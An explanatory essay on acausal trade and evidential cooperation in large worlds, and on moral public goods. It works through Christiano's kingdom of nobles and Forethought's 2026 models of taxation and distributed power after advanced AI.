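# Acausal Trade and Moral Public Goods, and Whether They Bear on the Governance of Advanced AI

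## What acausal trade and moral public goods are

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot affect or contact each other, where each acts on what its own choice implies about the other's. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to extreme poverty, but that none of them wants enough to pay for alone. The two ideas developed largely separately, the first in decision theory (the study of how an agent ought to choose) and the second in public economics. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a February 2026 paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, bases an argument about who should hold power on both.

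### A dilemma between near-copies

Two players in separate rooms must each choose, once, whether to cooperate or defect. They cannot communicate, and each cares only about their own winnings. If both cooperate, each gets $3. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting pays $5 instead of $3 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other player defects. In the standard analysis, both players therefore defect and get $1 each, although each would have gotten $3 if both had cooperated.

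Now suppose the players are near-copies, such as one program running on two machines with trivially different settings. One player's decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will too, because both reason in much the same way. If p is the probability that their choices match, a player who cooperates can expect 3p dollars. A player who defects gets $1 with probability p and $5 with probability 1 − p, for an expected 5 − 4p dollars. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3p > 5 − 4p, or when p is above 5/7 (about 71%). At p = 0.9, the cooperator expects $2.70 and the defector $1.40.

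Cooperating has the higher expected payoff only when a player's forecast of the other's choice depends on their own choice, so p should not be read as trust. A player who is 90% sure that the other will cooperate, and who would stay 90% sure after defecting, expects $2.70 from cooperating and $4.60 from defecting, so that kind of trust gives no reason to cooperate. Two agents are correlated when the choice of one is evidence about the choice of the other, though neither causes the other.

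Theories of rational choice differ on whether such evidence should count. Under causal decision theory, one should choose the act that causes the best results. Nothing a player does in one room causes anything in the other, so a causal decision theorist treats the other player's move as a fixed unknown and defects at every value of p, even against an exact duplicate.

Evidential decision theory is the view that you should choose the act that would lead you to expect the best results if you learned you had taken it. People who follow it do the calculation above and cooperate when p is greater than 5/7.

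Functional decision theory is the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. If both machines run the same procedure, the only outcomes on the table are $3 each and $1 each, and the player cooperates. A likeness with some other source, such as two strangers who happen to come from the same easy-going town, would not move a functional decision theorist in the same way. (The three views also divide over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor who fills boxes with money, which philosophers have argued over since 1969.)

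### Two forms of acausal trade

Few agents have copies, and acausal trade is the attempt to extend this reasoning to agents who differ, including in what they want. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the thinking took shape, gives a simple example. One agent mainly needs time to achieve its aims, and another mainly needs space. Either might end up in a world with little of what it needs and plenty of what the other needs. There, it can do almost nothing for its own aims but a great deal for the other's. Averaged over the worlds they might have ended up in, both do better if both follow the rule of serving the other's aims whenever this happens. They exchange no goods, and neither ever learns whether the other followed the rule.

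Reputation and punishment cannot enforce such a bargain, so one form of acausal trade relies on prediction. Each agent has a particular partner in mind and, as LessWrong describes, either simulates that partner or works out its behaviour analytically. It cooperates only if it finds that the partner will cooperate too. Oesterheld (2017) points out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that this leads to an infinite regress, because the first agent must work out what the second will do, which depends on what the second works out about the first.

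Programs that can read each other's source code can sometimes get out of this loop by using proof instead of simulation, as Barasz and colleagues showed in 2014. Each program searches for a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates if it finds one. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both searches would succeed and both programs would cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that such a proof exists. The theorem says that whenever a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Given enough time to search, both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate. A program that always defects cannot exploit such a partner, because the partner finds no proof of cooperation and also defects.

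An agent might plan to cheat at the last moment, but according to the LessWrong wiki, a sufficiently good predictor would foresee the cheating and withhold its own cooperation. This requires a very good predictor, and the wiki acknowledges that the trade fails if either side cannot predict the other, or if the weaker side has nothing the stronger side wants.

The other form, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), requires no model of a particular partner. EA Forum's *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, explains that a very large universe probably contains many agents much like oneself, and that someone who acts for their good thereby learns that they act for hers. Oesterheld illustrates this with a person who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly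 more, a gain of 1 by her own values, or build a happy society full of art and science, a gain of 100 by the values of distant agents who care about such things. Far away, another agent cares only about art and interesting things, and lives in a world that already has plenty of both but also much neglected misery. Each could do a lot for the other's values while giving up little by their own. If the two think alike about such choices, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps too.

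Another of Oesterheld's examples shows why the number of participants matters. Twenty people who think alike each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Anyone who cooperates adds $2 to the winnings of every other participant, while anyone who defects adds $5 to their own. A cooperator therefore gives up $5, but receives $38 if the other nineteen all cooperate. Cooperating is better news than defecting if it raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With two thousand participants, an increase of about an eighth of a percentage point would be enough. A large population can make up for a weak link between people's choices, so long as the link is real and each cooperator's help reaches everyone.

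Trade based on prediction works better the more each partner knows about the other, whereas trade based on correlation depends on each not knowing what the other will do. Oesterheld imagines a participant on her way to post a cooperative reply when a postal worker with a nearly flawless record tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about what they will do, so she no longer has a reason to cooperate, unless she had committed beforehand to ignore such tips. For the same reason, Oesterheld thinks the argument has little force between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about one another than their own decisions provide.

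Some writers use "acausal trade" only for the first form. Oesterheld says that people mostly discuss that form for superintelligent AI systems, while he thinks humans could already practise the second. But he also says the second may be a special case of the first, in which similarity links the parties and no one needs to model the others. The wider sense, which covers both forms, is more convenient.

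### Where the idea came from

The philosophers Lawrence Davis and Terence Horgan had made the basic argument for cooperating with people similar to oneself by 1977 and 1981 respectively. The version that lasted came from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). He described a letter he had sent to twenty friends, offering them the dilemma above with the same payoffs. Each friend would make a single choice, which would count against each of the other nineteen. Everyone would earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

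Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate, and he explained why with an analogy to arithmetic. Two schoolchildren on opposite coasts who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. He argued that ideal reasoners in identical positions must likewise reach the same answer, so the only real possibilities are that they all get $57 or all get $19, and each of them prefers $57. He called a group of reasoners superrational when they are rational, rely on each other to be rational, and rely on each other to rely on the group's rationality.

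Fourteen friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Some of the cooperators had reasons unlike Hofstadter's. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to be recorded in print as a defector. The most instructive reply came from Scott Buresh. He noticed that he felt drawn to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, correctly predicted six or seven cooperators, and defected. He used his own mind as evidence about the others, but then reasoned as though their choices would stay the same whatever he did. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that people reason superrationally, though it has no bearing on whether they should.

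Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) developed the argument much more fully. Drescher called it subjunctive reciprocity and used it to justify helping others quite generally. According to Oesterheld, he also saw that the person one helps need not be able to return the favour. Members of LessWrong read the book, and one of them transcribed *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), a talk Drescher gave on the same themes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, shared Hofstadter's intuition but didn't adopt his vocabulary. According to LessWrong, he wanted to reclaim the word "rational", and this led to functional decision theory. The forum also loosened Drescher's requirement that the agents be alike, and by March 2012 Joshua Fox and others had written its wiki article on trade between agents who might have little in common. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* still describes the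 idea as speculative.

In 2017, Oesterheld combined Hofstadter's argument with the idea of a universe large enough to hold a great many such reasoners. He called the combination multiverse-wide superrationality, and the name ECL came later. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published his paper, lists work on the subject up to 2025 in its *Overview* and says ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

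### Public goods, and the moral kind

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and people who didn't pay can't be kept from using it. For example, a flood bank might cost a village of a hundred households £5,000 and be worth £200 to each household, or £20,000 in total. No household will spend £5,000 to gain £200, and if the village collects donations, each household does best when the others pay. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding. Private giving therefore tends to underfund public goods even when everyone would be glad to have them, so villages and states commonly fund them through taxes.

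A moral public good benefits people by making the world go more as they think it should. When a famine ends, everyone who wanted it to end gets what they wanted, including those who gave nothing. Excluding people is even harder than with the flood bank. An engineer could perhaps leave one farm unprotected, but nobody can stop a stranger from being glad that fewer people are hungry. In *Moral public goods* (2020), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano counts among such goods help for the poor, the reduction of risks to human survival, the protection of nature, the arts and sciences, and better treatment of animals. He suspects that most public goods at the scale of a nation are of this moral kind.

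### Christiano's kingdom

Christiano explains the mechanism with an imaginary kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, so the nobles together earn about 90% of all income. Each person's welfare is the logarithm of their income, so doubling an income helps a peasant as much as a noble, and the benefit of an extra coin is inversely proportional to its owner's income. Each noble cares about himself as much as about all the peasants combined, so he gives one peasant's welfare a millionth of the weight he gives his own.

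Suppose a coin would do 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself. Each noble then values keeping a coin 100 times as much as giving it to a peasant, so they all keep their coins.

If a tax applies to all the nobles, then for every coin it takes from him, it takes 999 more from his peers, and the peasants receive a thousand. He values a coin given to the peasants at only a hundredth of a coin he keeps, so he would not give one alone, but he values the thousand coins raised by the tax at ten times the one he loses.

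How high would he want the tax to go? Set a peasant's income at 1 and a noble's at 10,000, let the nobles alone pay at a rate t, and divide the takings equally among the peasants. Each noble keeps a share 1 − t of his income. Since the nobles as a body earn ten times what the peasants earn as a body, each peasant's income rises from 1 to 1 + 10t. Compared with no tax, the noble's satisfaction changes by

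ln(1 − t) + ln(1 + 10t),

where the first term is his own loss and the second is the peasants' gain as he weighs it. The sum is greatest where 1/(1 − t) equals 10/(1 + 10t), and that gives t = 0.45.

| Tax rate | Noble's income | Peasant's income | Change in the noble's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 8,000 | 3 | +0.88 |
| 45% | 5,500 | 5.5 | +1.11 |
| 70% | 3,000 | 8 | +0.88 |
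| 90% | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 95% | 500 | 10.5 | −0.64 |

At a tax of 45%, the nobles and the peasants have equal total incomes, and by Christiano's account this is roughly where further redistribution stops being a good deal for the nobles. Yet he also writes that the nobles prefer a tax of 90%. IssaRice also gets 90% in *Moral public goods example*, a worked note on a machine-learning wiki, by solving for the highest tax a noble would accept. The equation is (1 − t)(1 + 10t) = 1, and its only nonzero solution is 0.9. So 90% is the break-even rate, at which a noble is exactly as content as with no tax, and it is twice the rate he would choose.

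Unlike in this calculation, the tax in Christiano's post falls on everyone and pays everyone an equal share, including the nobles. This makes little difference. The best rate is still about 45%, and a 90% tax becomes slightly better than none, so his statement is true as a comparison with no tax.

The result depends on how income is divided between nobles and peasants. In this model the break-even rate is 1 minus the ratio of the peasants' total income to the nobles', and the best rate is half of that. If the nobles' total is no larger than the peasants', both rates are zero, however rich each noble is. No modern country looks like the kingdom, where one person in a thousand has nine-tenths of the income, and Christiano chose the figures for clarity. In the discussion under the post he gave a less extreme example, with a billion rich people and a billion poor. Each rich person cares about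 himself five times as much as about all the poor together, and a dollar does a hundred times more good in a poor person's hands. No rich person gives, because he cares almost nothing about any one poor person. All of them would still vote for a tax that moved a dollar from every rich person to every poor one, because each would value the gain to the poor at twenty times his own loss.

Every noble in the kingdom wants the tax, but each still has an incentive to free-ride by avoiding it himself. A noble who got a private exemption while the rest paid 45% would gain about 1.70 on the table's scale, compared with 1.11 if he paid too. The model also assumes that the nobles earn as much under the tax as before and that they all care equally about the peasants. Christiano concedes that the second assumption is false of real people, some of whom care about nobody else and would lose from the tax.

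The near-copies and the nobles face the same problem, since they all want a gain that none of them can secure by acting alone. In the kingdom, a tax makes the other nobles contribute. Acausal trade has no such enforcement, and each agent has only the evidence that its own choice gives about what the others will do. A noble could reason from the same kind of evidence. Suppose he takes his giving a coin as evidence that each of the other 999 nobles is more likely to give one. He needs about a hundred coins to reach the peasants for each one he gives, so an increase of ten percentage points in each noble's likelihood of giving is enough. An evidential decision theorist in his place would then give without a tax, while a causal decision theorist would still keep the coin.

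## The case for spreading power and taxing for shared moral aims

Christiano's nobles wanted the tax partly because a coin did much more for a peasant than for a noble. Forethought makes a similar argument that applies even in a world with no poor people. It requires only that many people can pay and that each puts at least a little value on something all the others value too.

### A million galaxy owners

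Suppose that after an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly speed up the development of better ones, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They will never visit, so an owner's interest in her galaxy is mostly moral or ideological. She can fill it with simulations of herself, an idiosyncratic good that other owners barely value, or with a consensus good that every owner values, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Each owner values her own simulations a thousand times as much as the consensus good. Her preferences are linear, so a second galaxy of either good is worth as much to her as the first.

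Suppose an owner values a galaxy of her own simulations at 1 and a galaxy of the consensus good at 0.001. Acting alone, she chooses the simulations and gets 1. If all million owners agree to produce the consensus good, each benefits from a million galaxies of it, worth 1,000 to her. This thousandfold gain is the number of owners divided by how many times more each values her own good than the consensus good, or 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000. With a thousand owners, the agreement would gain them nothing, and with five hundred it would halve what each gets.

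Every owner still has an incentive to cheat. If one kept her galaxy for simulations while the others honoured the agreement, she would get 1 from her own galaxy and 999.999 from the rest. Her total of 1,000.999 is slightly more than the 1,000 she gets by taking part. If everyone reasons this way, they all end up back at 1.

As far as Forethought knows, the economist Milton Friedman was the first to describe this problem for moral aims, in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He thought public pressure could get everyone to contribute in a small community, but much less easily in a large and impersonal one. (Christiano's post was a reply to Friedman's son David, who had overlooked the point.)

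### Ten billion people with $100 trillion

Forethought's main model adds ordinary needs to the story. Ten billion people live in a world with $100 trillion to spend on three goods, each priced at $1 a unit. The first good, basics, covers food, shelter and personal luxuries, and it has diminishing returns, so each further dollar spent on it adds less than the last. The other two are an idiosyncratic good and a consensus good, and preferences for both are linear. If a person spends x dollars on basics and y on her idiosyncratic good, and everyone together spends g on the consensus good, her satisfaction is

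u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

Forethought chose the figures only for illustration. An extra dollar always adds 0.025 if spent on the idiosyncratic good and five trillionths if spent on the consensus good. An extra dollar on basics adds 1/(2√x), where x is the amount spent on basics. This starts high and falls to 0.025 when x reaches $400.

A sole ruler who owns everything therefore spends $400 on basics and the rest of the $100 trillion on her idiosyncratic good. She spends nothing on the consensus good because, however much she has already bought, another dollar on her idiosyncratic good adds five billion times as much to her satisfaction.

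Suppose instead that the money is divided equally, so that each person has $10,000 to spend separately. Each faces the same choice as the ruler and makes it the same way, spending $400 on basics and $9,600 on the idiosyncratic good. Across ten billion people, that totals $4 trillion and $96 trillion. The consensus good still gets nothing, because a person who gives a dollar to it on her own adds only five trillionths to her satisfaction.

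Suppose instead that the ten billion people can set a levy that everyone must pay. Each extra dollar per person raises $10 billion for the consensus good, which adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to everyone's satisfaction. That is twice what a dollar of the idiosyncratic good adds, so people would rather give up the idiosyncratic good entirely. They would also cut back on basics until the last dollar spent on them adds 1/(2√x) = 0.05, which happens at $100. Each person keeps $100 and pays $9,900, so the consensus good gets $99 trillion.

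| Who decides | Basics | Idiosyncratic goods | Consensus good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sole ruler | $400 | $100 trillion less $400 | $0 |
| Ten billion people without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's satisfaction from 260 (20 from basics and 240 from the idiosyncratic good) to 505 (10 from basics and 495 from the consensus good). Everyone is better off by their own standards, but only about twice as well off, even though nearly all spending now goes to the consensus good, up from none. The galaxy owners did far better because there were a thousand times as many of them as needed, compared with only twice as many people here. The temptation to cheat is also larger here, because a person who escaped the levy while everyone else paid would have a satisfaction of about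 755.

The minimum number of contributors is 0.025 ÷ (5 × 10⁻¹²), or 5 billion. If only 4 billion people paid, a one-dollar levy on each would add 0.02 to each person's satisfaction, so they would all rather spend the dollar on their own good. With 6 billion, it would add 0.03, and they would each put everything beyond about $278 into the consensus good. Because the preferences are linear, people switch abruptly from giving nothing to giving almost everything.

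How evenly wealth is spread among the contributors also matters. Suppose the levy takes the same percentage of everyone's wealth. A person with $10,000 then pays one dollar of every $10 billion it raises. A person with $1 million pays one dollar of every $100 million, which is far too little in return if she values a dollar spent on herself five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared aim. In this model, anyone with more than $20,000, twice the average, would vote against the levy.

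Nobody knows how strongly future people will prefer their own goods. Forethought tentatively considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. The number of people who would have to share power therefore ranges from thousands to billions.

Christiano's argument holds for a wide range of attitudes among the nobles, though one commenter under his post suspected that the example was finely tuned, with nobles just charitable enough to support redistribution but not charitable enough to give. A noble would give on his own if he valued a peasant's welfare at more than a ten-thousandth of his own, and he would oppose even a small tax only if he valued it at less than a ten-millionth. The upper limit is a thousand times the lower one because a thousand nobles pay the tax. The corresponding factor is a million for the galaxy owners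 and ten billion in the model with ten billion people, so people in a large enough group can be very selfish and still want the tax.

### How this differs from ordinary moral trade

People who disagree about morality can also gain by bargaining with each other. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of two friends, Victoria, who is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the same cause if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the deal makes the world better. Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

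Another of Ord's examples comes closer to Forethought's idea. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Since the two gifts would roughly cancel out, they agree to send both to Oxfam, a charity they both support. The deal can work even if they disagree about some of the facts. If each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each sees the two political gifts together as worth about $500 to their own side. They would still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam as long as a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

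Like the galaxy owners, Rebecca and Christopher move their money to a shared cause, but they gain mainly because they stop working against each other. The galaxy owners' simulations don't harm anyone else's aims, so the owners' gain comes from the number of people who switch.

Forethought counts its own proposal as a kind of moral trade and compares it with the more usual kind, in which people with different values find a compromise. For example, one galaxy might belong to a person who cares only about pleasure and another to a person who cares only about freedom. Each could run a society that provides nearly all the pleasure and freedom a galaxy can hold. If this hybrid achieves 99.999% of what each owner could want from a galaxy, each gets 1.99998 galaxies' worth of value from the pair, compared with 1 if they don't trade. With linear preferences, two such owners can at most double what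 they had. For a hundredfold gain, a hundred owners would have to find one kind of society that was nearly ideal by all their different values, and Forethought doubts that one would exist in most cases.

In both kinds of trade, the gain is the number of participants times the share of a galaxy's possible value that each gets from the agreed use. The two owners each get a share close to 1, so their gain is just under 2. The million galaxy owners each get a share of only a thousandth, so their gain is 1,000. Forethought expects larger gains from consensus goods when there are many participants with linear preferences, because a hybrid becomes harder to design with each new set of values it must satisfy, while a consensus good needs no redesign when another person who values it joins.

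The proposal's weakness is that it depends on many people valuing the same thing. If their values had nothing in common, they would have no consensus good to fund. They also wouldn't need a deal if they all came to want exactly the same things, because everyone would fund those things anyway. Forethought thinks it reasonably likely that people will keep some aims they share and some they don't.

### Who should hold power, and who should tax

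Forethought concludes that power should be widely distributed, provided that people can coordinate on a large scale. Advanced AI might concentrate power instead, and *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought's April 2026 follow-up, describes several ways this could happen. A small group in AI companies or governments could use AI to seize power and keep it permanently. Automation could move income from workers to the much smaller group of people who own capital. Or one country could come to dominate the world, leaving political power with its citizens or rulers. Any of these would reduce the number of value systems among the people who shape the future and, in the model, the number of contributors. If a thousand people took over the world and shared it equally, they would fund a consensus good only if each valued her own good less than a thousand times as much as the consensus good.

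But spreading power does not increase funding for the consensus good unless people can also make each other contribute. In the table, ten billion uncoordinated people give as little to it as the sole ruler does. With some other kinds of preferences, they would give even less than a ruler. Forethought therefore opposes both futures in which individuals have complete control of their own resources and futures with millions of independent states and no way to compel contributions.

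The proposal involves compulsion, and a commenter on Christiano's post called such coercive force an "active ingredient" in the state's feeding of the hungry. Forethought agrees that government compulsion is what has historically worked at scale. Social pressure may reach only a few hundred or a few thousand people, as Friedman's remark about small communities suggests. Forethought had at first hoped that voluntary contracts would be enough, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. It therefore favours keeping one government, or a fairly small number of them, that can tax citizens to fund the consensus goods they vote for. These governments could also pay for protection against dangers to whole galaxies.

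Under linear preferences, a state can fund the consensus good without help from other states if it has more taxpayers than the ratio by which each of them prefers her own good. Suppose the ratio is a million and a country has 60 million taxpayers, all of whom value the consensus good. A levy of $1 each raises $60 million, which is worth as much to each taxpayer as $60 spent on her own good. This holds whatever other countries do, because their contributions don't make her country's any less valuable. Even if there were a hundred such countries, each would have reason to pay without a treaty.

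At the main model's ratio of five billion, however, three equal states of 3.3 billion people would each fund nothing unless they could bind one another. The case for a world government, or something close to it, therefore depends on the upper end of Forethought's range. Lower ratios would allow for many large states.

Forethought's earlier *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* argues that humanity is very unlikely to reach a nearly ideal future by default, and that people will have to try really hard to bring one about. If the 2026 argument is right, though, it may be enough for a great many people to care a little. If everyone in the main model valued the consensus good ten times as much as before, a levy of a dollar a head would add 0.5 to each person's satisfaction. Each would then keep $1 for basics and pay $9,999, only 1% more than the $9,900 they already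 paid. Once people can coordinate, making them more altruistic changes little, and which goods they agree on matters much more.

The paper presents these conclusions as tentative and adds in a footnote that people should weigh this argument for distributing power against the many other considerations. Forethought also thinks acausal cooperation could lead even a sole ruler to fund consensus goods, which would make the distribution of power on Earth less important.

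### Minorities who would pay for what they do not want

The paper seems to have drawn little public debate so far. The copy that Forethought posted on the EA Forum on 24 February 2026 has three comments, and the April follow-up has none, according to the forum's *Moral trade* topic page. Forethought itself raises one of the main objections, which is that a government makes everyone pay, including people who do not value the good. Even in a democracy, a minority's causes may go unfunded while its taxes pay for things it is indifferent to.

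The main model can show how much such a minority might lose. Suppose a billion of the ten billion people place no value on the consensus good. With no levy, each of them has a satisfaction of 260, like everyone else. If each must pay the $9,900 levy along with the rest, they keep $100 for basics and their satisfaction falls to 10.

The majority would still gain from the tax even if the minority were exempt. With nine billion contributors, a levy of a dollar a head would add 0.045 to each one's satisfaction, well above the 0.025 each would get by spending that dollar on their own goods. Each contributor's satisfaction would be about 456, compared with 505 if the minority paid too and 260 if nobody did. But if the tax office could not detect false claims, most people would have a reason to claim the exemption even though they value the good. Someone who falsely claimed to be indifferent would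 keep her $10,000, enjoy what the others paid for, and reach about 704.

A majority can also use a tax to pass its costs on to others. Suppose that six billion of ten billion people value the consensus good, but each of them values a dollar spent on her own goods eight billion times as much as a dollar spent on the consensus good. The other four billion don't value it at all. If only the supporters paid a dollar each, each would get back something worth 75 cents to her, so they would not agree to do this among themselves. If they can tax all ten billion people a dollar each, each supporter gets back $1.25 for her dollar and votes for the tax. Each supporter gains 25 cents, and each of the other four billion people loses a dollar. A tax like this lacks the justification that the galaxy owners' agreement had, because it makes many of the people who pay it worse off by their own standards.

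Some minorities would have a milder complaint. Forethought describes a nationalist who values a unit of resources at 1 if he spends it on himself, at 0.01 if it benefits his nation, and at 0.0001 if it goes to a good that the whole world values. He has a billion like-minded compatriots in a world of ten billion people. If the nationalists each contribute one unit to their nation, he gets 10 million in value for the unit he gives up. If everyone in the world contributes one unit to the global good, he gets 1 million. He would rather tax his compatriots for the nation, but if the world outvotes him, he is still far better off than with no tax.

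Forethought accepts that taxation treats some people unfairly. It would prefer to let any group fund the goods its members share without forcing others to pay, but it has found no voluntary system that reliably prevents free-riding, so it still considers government funding the best available approach. It also expects that coalitions will rarely do great damage by other people's standards, because most people's values are not directly opposed.

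This reply gives a reason to prefer taxation to having no way to fund consensus goods, but it doesn't settle how far a majority's power to tax should extend. One possible limit is to fund a consensus good only if its supporters would still want the tax if they alone had to pay it. That rule would block the tax that shifts its costs onto four billion others. It would still allow the tax that takes $9,900 from each of a billion indifferent people, because the nine billion who value the good would be willing to pay for it themselves.

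## The case for encouraging acausal cooperation

A tax works only on people whom a government can reach and compel. Forethought's second proposal is to encourage evidential cooperation in large worlds, which needs no government and could motivate even a person who ruled the whole world.

### From a large universe to a reason to help

The argument starts with the size of the universe, which probably extends far beyond the part we can see and may have no end. In 2003 the cosmologist Max Tegmark, quoted by Oesterheld, called a spatially infinite universe "the simplest and most popular" model. Other theories also imply a vast number of civilisations. If the universe expands and collapses in endless cycles, they arise one after another. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which between 10% and 50% of physicists accepted in tentative polls, they exist in parallel branches. The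 argument needs only one of these theories to be true.

Someone who gives a populous universe only a 50% chance still has a reason to act as though she lives in one, because her choice matters far more if many others' choices are correlated with hers. This doesn't work for every set of values, since a person who cares about average welfare across the universe has more influence if the universe is small. The argument can also fail if the universe is too big. If every possible world exists, as some philosophers believe, everything happens somewhere whatever anyone does, and no act seems better than any other.

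In a large enough population, some agents will think about problems like this one much as we do, and even a weak correlation with each of them can add up to many more cooperators. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents have no correlation with us. If a billion others remain, and our cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators. He denies that this is a bet on a tiny chance of a huge prize. Someone who draws many balls from a box in which one in a thousand is blue can be almost certain of getting some blue ones. The comparison holds only if the agents' choices are mostly independent of one another. If the one percentage point instead represents a 1% chance that the whole line of reasoning is right, there is a 1% chance of getting all the extra cooperators and a 99% chance of getting none.

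Some agents might be inclined to do the opposite of what we do, but a large group can't consist mainly of opposites. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always match. Oesterheld calculates that when n agents each make a yes-or-no choice, the average covariance between pairs (a measure of how far their choices move together) can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is almost zero when n is large.

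These agents must also want different things, or they would have nothing to trade. Oesterheld argues that how an agent makes decisions puts little limit on what it wants. He imagines twenty sadists playing a donation game in which the prizes are hours spent torturing someone. If they think alike, they should cooperate, which gets each of them more hours without making them any kinder.

Oesterheld lists several further conditions for taking part. A participant must care about the state of the world, not only about her own conduct or state of mind, and must also care about places she cannot affect. Other agents must be able to work out roughly what she values and have some power to provide it, and she must benefit on balance. He thinks most people partly meet the first condition. In a survey of philosophers that he cites, only 23.6% described themselves as consequentialists, who judge acts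 by their results, but 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five. Whether people care about distant places is less clear. Most people in rich countries would rescue a child from a nearby pond but give little to people far away.

It is unclear whether anyone could know what aliens value, and an attempt to serve their values could go wrong by missing just one. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile in this way. A mind that had all of them except a dislike of boredom might replay one ideal experience until the end of time. Oesterheld replies that a cooperator does not have to match one particular set of values. A near miss on one civilisation's values will suit another's if the values of evolved beings lie close together, but it may suit nobody if they form small, scattered clusters.

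An agent may have reason to help others who cannot help her. Suppose that A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A, and that helping costs the giver 1 and gains the recipient 5. B cannot repay A, but if all three reason alike, A's decision to help is evidence that C will help her, so she can expect to end up 4 ahead. All of this assumes that such evidence is a reason to act, which causal decision theorists deny.

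### Which compromise to serve

Oesterheld works out a simple case in which a cooperator should give her own values no priority over other agents' values. There are n agents whose choices always match. Each can produce either an amount b of what she herself values or an amount c of what each of k randomly chosen agents values. If everyone helps others, any one agent has a k/n chance of benefiting from each of the n helpers, so she can expect n × (k/n) × c = kc. Helping is better for her when kc is greater than b. If each agent can help only one other, she should do so whenever she can do even slightly more for the other's values than for her own.

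Oesterheld concludes that all the cooperators should pursue one compromise, a weighted sum of everyone's values. The weights are hard to choose because satisfaction has no natural unit for comparing a millionaire's with a beggar's. One method rescales each person's satisfaction to run from 0 to 1 and adds up the results. The millionaire might then have to spend half her money on the beggar's aims and get little in return, so she would be better off not cooperating. Oesterheld therefore looks for weights that give everyone the same gain, but he does not settle how to measure that gain.

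Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats choosing a compromise as a bargaining problem, even though nobody bargains. He proves that cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities to reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. He would pick the outcome first rather than the weights, and suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have had without a deal. Because this solution follows from a few plausible principles, agents who cannot communicate might each expect the others to settle on it, as two people who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main station.

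One of Treutlein's examples shows where the gains come from. Alice has 10 units of resources in her world, and Bob has 5 in his. Each unit spent on Alice's aims, in either world, is worth 1 to her. Bob's aims have diminishing returns in each world separately, so z units spent on them in one world are worth √(2z) to him. If each serves only their own aims, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. But the first units spent on Bob's aims in Alice's world would do far more for him than the last ones he spends in his own. The product of their gains is greatest when each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's aims and the rest on Alice's. Alice then gets 11.31 and Bob gets 3.84, even though total spending on his aims falls from 5 units to 3.69.

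Real cooperators would not know who the others were or what they wanted. Treutlein therefore assigns each agent a type, which covers both its values and its circumstances, and gives each type beliefs about how common the others are. In a large population, what an agent produces for herself matters very little next to what everyone else produces. A compromise then benefits an agent of type t if

Σ p(t′ | t) × (gain from type t′) > p(t | t) × (loss from type t).

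Here p(t′ | t) is the probability that an agent of type t assigns to any other agent being of type t′, and the sum covers every type except her own. The right-hand side accounts for other agents of her type, who also stop serving their shared values when they join the compromise. If she is certain that everyone else is of her type, she has nothing to gain from joining.

Doubt about the other types can quickly shrink the gains from cooperation. Treutlein models two types with equal resources and diminishing returns from spending on their aims. If satisfaction rises with the square root of spending, the gains fall roughly with the square of the probability each type assigns to the other. Halving that probability leaves about a quarter of the gains, because each type gives less to a partner it thinks is rare and expects less in return. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, the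 gains fall more slowly.

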